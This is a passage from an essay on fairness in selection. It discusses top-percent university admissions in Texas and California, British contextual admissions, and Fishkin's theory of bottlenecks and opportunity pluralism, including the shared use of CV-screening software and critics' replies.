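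Arif Khan and colleagues see the law firm's rule as a compromise between two aims: rewarding the qualifications people already have, and treating every decision as a way to share out chances to gain new ones. They place these aims at opposite ends of a spectrum. A king who wants to know whether anyone can outrun him needs only the first aim, so a race open to everybody is fair even if some runners are barefoot. Lending belongs near the same end. Talent show judges who listen without seeing the singers mostly reward present ability, but they may also favour singers who would benefit most from coaching and a live audience. Universities can give more weight to the second aim, since their purpose is to teach. Where discrimination shuts a whole group out of most good positions, selectors might pursue only the second aim.

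The spectrum helps selectors see what they are choosing between, but they have to decide for themselves how much weight each aim deserves. The second aim, sharing out opportunities fairly, also brings back part of the judgement that the law firm avoided, because selectors have to know whose circumstances have given them few opportunities. They don't have to work out how hard anyone tried, or how many points someone lost because of a bad school.

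### Admitting the top of every school

Texas has used a simple version of this idea for almost thirty years. In May 1997, after a court ruling ended affirmative action at the state's universities, the legislature guaranteed by law that students in the top tenth of their class at a Texas public high school could attend any public university in the state. The rule works like Roemer's ranking within types, with each school as a type. It mattered most at the University of Texas at Austin, the most selective campus.

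Black, Denning and Rothstein (2022), in *Winners and Losers?*, studied students who left school between 1996 and 2002. They compared two groups before and after the rule took effect. One group ranked in the top tenth at schools that had sent few students to Austin, so the rule helped them. The other ranked just below the top tenth at schools that had sent many, so they were likely to lose places. The state had no records of class rank from before the rule, so the researchers trained an algorithm on later students to predict which earlier students would have been in the top tenth. They compared each group's change with that of students the rule probably didn't affect, assuming that all three groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

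The table gives the main results, which come from NBER's *Results of Texas’s Experiment in Increasing College Diversity* (2020), a summary of the study.

| Outcome | Students likely to gain access | Students likely to lose access |
|---|---|---|
| Attending the Austin campus | Up 5.3 percentage points | Down 3.7 percentage points |
| Graduating from a four-year college in Texas | Up 3.7 percentage points | No significant change |
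| Earnings about a decade after school | Higher | No significant change |

The first group also became 3.9 percentage points more likely to graduate from Austin, which suggests that about three in four of the extra students finished their degrees there. Their graduation rate was close to the campus average, so Black and colleagues found little sign that their courses were too hard for them. The researchers are less sure about the higher earnings, because that result depends more on how they analysed the data. In an earlier draft, Black, Denning and Rothstein (2019) found that the rule made these students less likely to earn a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

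About two-thirds of the students who lost a place at Austin went to less selective four-year universities in Texas, and the rest went to community colleges. Black and colleagues suggest, but cannot prove, that these students did just as well because their families could give them more support. If so, Austin helped the disadvantaged students more than the others, and Durlauf's prospective merit depends on that comparison.

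These results are limited evidence about separating effort from luck, because the students who gained access already had higher test scores and had taken more advanced courses than the students who lost it. By those measures, Texas didn't have to give up present skill to admit them.

From 2001 to 2011, the University of California guaranteed a place on at least one of its campuses to the top 4 per cent of students at each participating high school. Four campuses gave these students a large advantage in admissions. Irvine, for example, admitted about half of the applicants from California's weakest schools who fell just short of the top 4 per cent, and about 90 per cent of those who just reached it. Students admitted because of the policy had similar school grades to other students on the four campuses, but SAT scores about 150 points lower.

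Zachary Bleemer compared applicants just above and just below the cut-off, who were otherwise almost identical. His *What is the value of a UC degree for disadvantaged students?*, published by the university in 2022, estimates that enrolling at one of the four campuses made these students 15 to 20 percentage points more likely to graduate within five years and raised their pay in their late twenties by about $20,000 a year. An earlier draft, *Top Percent Policies and the Return to Postsecondary Selectivity* (2021), has larger estimates and concludes that these students gained at least as much from a selective university as classmates with higher test scores did. The method applies only to students near the cut-off, so students much further down the class might not benefit in the same way.

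The policy did less to change who attended the four campuses. About 600 students a year got in because of it, and two-thirds of them came from families with below-average incomes. But the number of lower-income students on the four campuses rose by only about 100 a year, so many of the students who lost places must also have come from lower-income families.

Many Texas schools hardly took part. An early version of a study by Daniel Klasik and Kalena Cortes, described in The Hechinger Report, found that 775 of the state's 1,700 public high schools had sent no students to Austin or Texas A&M, the state's two leading campuses, in the years before the rule. Only seven of those schools began to send students regularly, and nearly half sent nobody in the next 18 years. The published version, *Uniform Admissions, Unequal Access* (Klasik and Cortes, 2022), reports that schools outside the suburbs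 became more likely to send students, but it still finds little or no gain in fairness overall. Visits to neglected schools, combined with modest scholarships, worked better, making a school 13 per cent more likely to send students to Texas A&M and 17 per cent more likely to send them to Austin.

The guarantee has also become harder to get. So many students want to go to Austin that the law lets the university limit automatic admission to 75 per cent of its places for new students from Texas. According to the Texas Education Agency's *The University of Texas at Austin Automatic Admission Policy* (2025), students entering in 2027 will have to be in the top 5 per cent of their class to be admitted automatically.

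A rule like this treats everyone at a school as having the same circumstances, so a cleaner's son who ranks just below the cut-off at a rich school gets no help from it. Selectors can adopt such a rule without judging who tried hardest. Texas wanted to keep its campuses diverse, and a university might believe that the best students from weak schools will do well. But a university that admitted these students because it took their rank as a sign of greater effort would have to defend Roemer's assumptions.

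### Contextual admissions in Britain

British universities make a similar adjustment, but with more discretion. Under contextual admissions, they consider an applicant's school, neighbourhood or family circumstances alongside their grades, and often accept lower grades from disadvantaged applicants. In July 2026 Universities UK, which represents the universities, published a guide to doing this fairly and openly (Fryer, Deeks and colleagues, *UUK Contextual Admissions Guidance*, 2026). At the same time, the Sutton Trust, a social mobility charity, reported "good evidence" that contextual admissions can widen access without lowering standards (Times Higher Education, *Be clear on contextual admissions policy, universities told*, 2026).

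Universities are still working out how to evaluate their own policies. In November 2026 TASO, a British organisation that studies what helps disadvantaged students, announced that it was helping six universities and colleges set out how their contextual admissions are supposed to work.

Suppose a university asks most applicants for three A grades but accepts three Bs from applicants at struggling schools. If students with three Bs from those schools do as well in their degrees as students with three As from elsewhere, the university is only correcting an inaccurate measure, as the insurance company would be if it read Ines's 82 as 77. If they do somewhat worse and the university admits them anyway, it needs another reason. It might expect them to gain more from the course, or it might want to correct for their bad luck, though it would be correcting by the same amount for everyone at the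 school.

### Making less depend on each selection

Better tests, lotteries and contextual offers all change who gets through a selection. Joseph Fishkin asks why so much should depend on getting through it. In his Brookings article, he imagines a perfectly fair test at eighteen that permanently decides who gets the best jobs. Everyone has an equal chance, but people who fail have no later chance at those jobs. Jain and colleagues make a similar point about the warrior society. Even if the state raised every child in a warrior academy from birth, a child with a gift for writing would still have only one way to succeed.

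Fishkin calls such a test a bottleneck, meaning a narrow place that people must pass through to reach a wide range of opportunities. A university degree can be a bottleneck, and so can money or a clean criminal record. A bottleneck is more severe the more people and opportunities it affects, and the more strictly it excludes those who don't pass. It is also more or less legitimate, depending on whether it serves a good purpose. Fishkin thinks a severe bottleneck deserves attention even when it is legitimate.

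Governments and employers can help people through a bottleneck or around it. In Brookings' *From Bottlenecks to Opportunity Pluralism*, Fishkin gives the example of a country where most good jobs require English. The government can offer more English lessons, and employers can reorganise work so that fewer jobs need the language. Similarly, the state can help more students pay for college, and employers can stop requiring degrees for jobs that don't need them. If the bottleneck is racial discrimination, only helping people around it makes sense, because nobody should have to pass as a member of another race.

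Fishkin's wider aim is what he calls opportunity pluralism. People would have varied ideas of a good life, and fewer of the things they want would go only to those who rank highest. Many routes would lead to each goal, and many different institutions would control those routes. On The Inequality Podcast, Fishkin said he had become especially interested in letting people start a degree or a new career later in life. He also admires Germany's respect for technical training. Durlauf added that debates about admission usually take the number of places as fixed, although universities such as Yale and Chicago could grow.

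Jain and colleagues apply the theory to hiring software. They cite research from 2020 finding that more than 30 per cent of the hundred largest American companies used the same service to screen CVs. If that service wrongly rejects someone, it may do so at many companies. Suppose Daniel applies to ten employers and has a 20 per cent chance of passing each one's screening. If they decide independently, he has about an 89 per cent chance of passing at least once. If all ten use the same model and it treats his applications alike, his chance is still 20 per cent.

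For Jain and colleagues, the goal is for many different kinds of people to be able to reach opportunities they value, and using many different models is only a means to it. Ten models that all prefer the same applicants wouldn't help, but a single model with some randomness might be enough. The researchers want regulators to check whether the same people are being rejected everywhere, since no employer can see its competitors' decisions. American regulators already look into a hiring procedure when it selects one protected group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group. But that rule applies to one employer at a time, and it wouldn't protect someone whom every employer rejects for a gap in their CV.

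Employers may gain from variety too. If they all rank applicants the same way, they compete for the same few people, each of whom can take only one job. But variety doesn't create more jobs, so if Daniel gets one because an employer changed its model, someone else doesn't get it.

This approach mostly avoids judging effort and luck, because selectors consider how much depends on a decision instead of who deserves to win. But they may still have to make that judgement when working out the details. Jain and colleagues suggest that employers could let applicants explain a gap in their CV, for example if they were ill or caring for a child. Marta could then say she had been looking after her father, but the employer would have to decide which explanations were good enough.

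### Is opportunity pluralism a new idea?

Fishkin presents pluralism as a replacement for equal opportunity, which he considers impossible to achieve. Yuval Levin replies in Brookings' *In Praise of Unachievable Goals* that an ideal can guide people who will never reach it. He quotes Abraham Lincoln, who described equality as a standard that a free society should keep approaching, "even though never perfectly attained". Levin also thinks that more routes to success make opportunities more equal, and that Fishkin has therefore described a means to equal opportunity. Fishkin partly agrees, and calls loosening bottlenecks a direction of effort more than an end.

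A partial correction for luck can make a decision worse, as Baiasu's example of the three college applicants showed. This is a problem for a defender of separating effort from luck who borrows Levin's argument to say that a rough correction is better than none. Opening an evening course gives people another route even if nobody can measure how equal their opportunities have become.

Albertsen also doubts that Fishkin's theory differs much from existing ones. Most accounts of equal opportunity already consider whether people are able to use their opportunities. If opportunities must also be worth the same to everyone who has them, a society with only one kind of success would fail, since people want different things. Albertsen thinks Fishkin is probably right about discrimination, but suspects that other theories would reach the same conclusions.

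The economist François Maniquet (2017) argues in *Opportunities, Welfare, and Social Justice* that Fishkin's theory conflicts deeply with how economists understand two values, responsibility and respect for people's preferences. Fishkin's skier example shows how the conflict over preferences could arise. The girl in Florida never wanted to ski, so an economist who judges her life by her own preferences might conclude that she has lost nothing. For Fishkin, part of the problem is that she never had the chance to form that ambition. Maniquet still thinks Fishkin's way of looking at opportunities could help economists improve their definitions of well-being and social justice.

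Responsibility is also the issue on which luck egalitarians have most reason to hesitate. An evening course can accept both Kit and a classmate who quit studying to play video games, without finding out why either of them stopped. But Albertsen points out that Fishkin says little about people who squander their opportunities. If the classmate wastes this chance as well, Fishkin's theory leaves open whether it is just for him to end up worse off than Kit.
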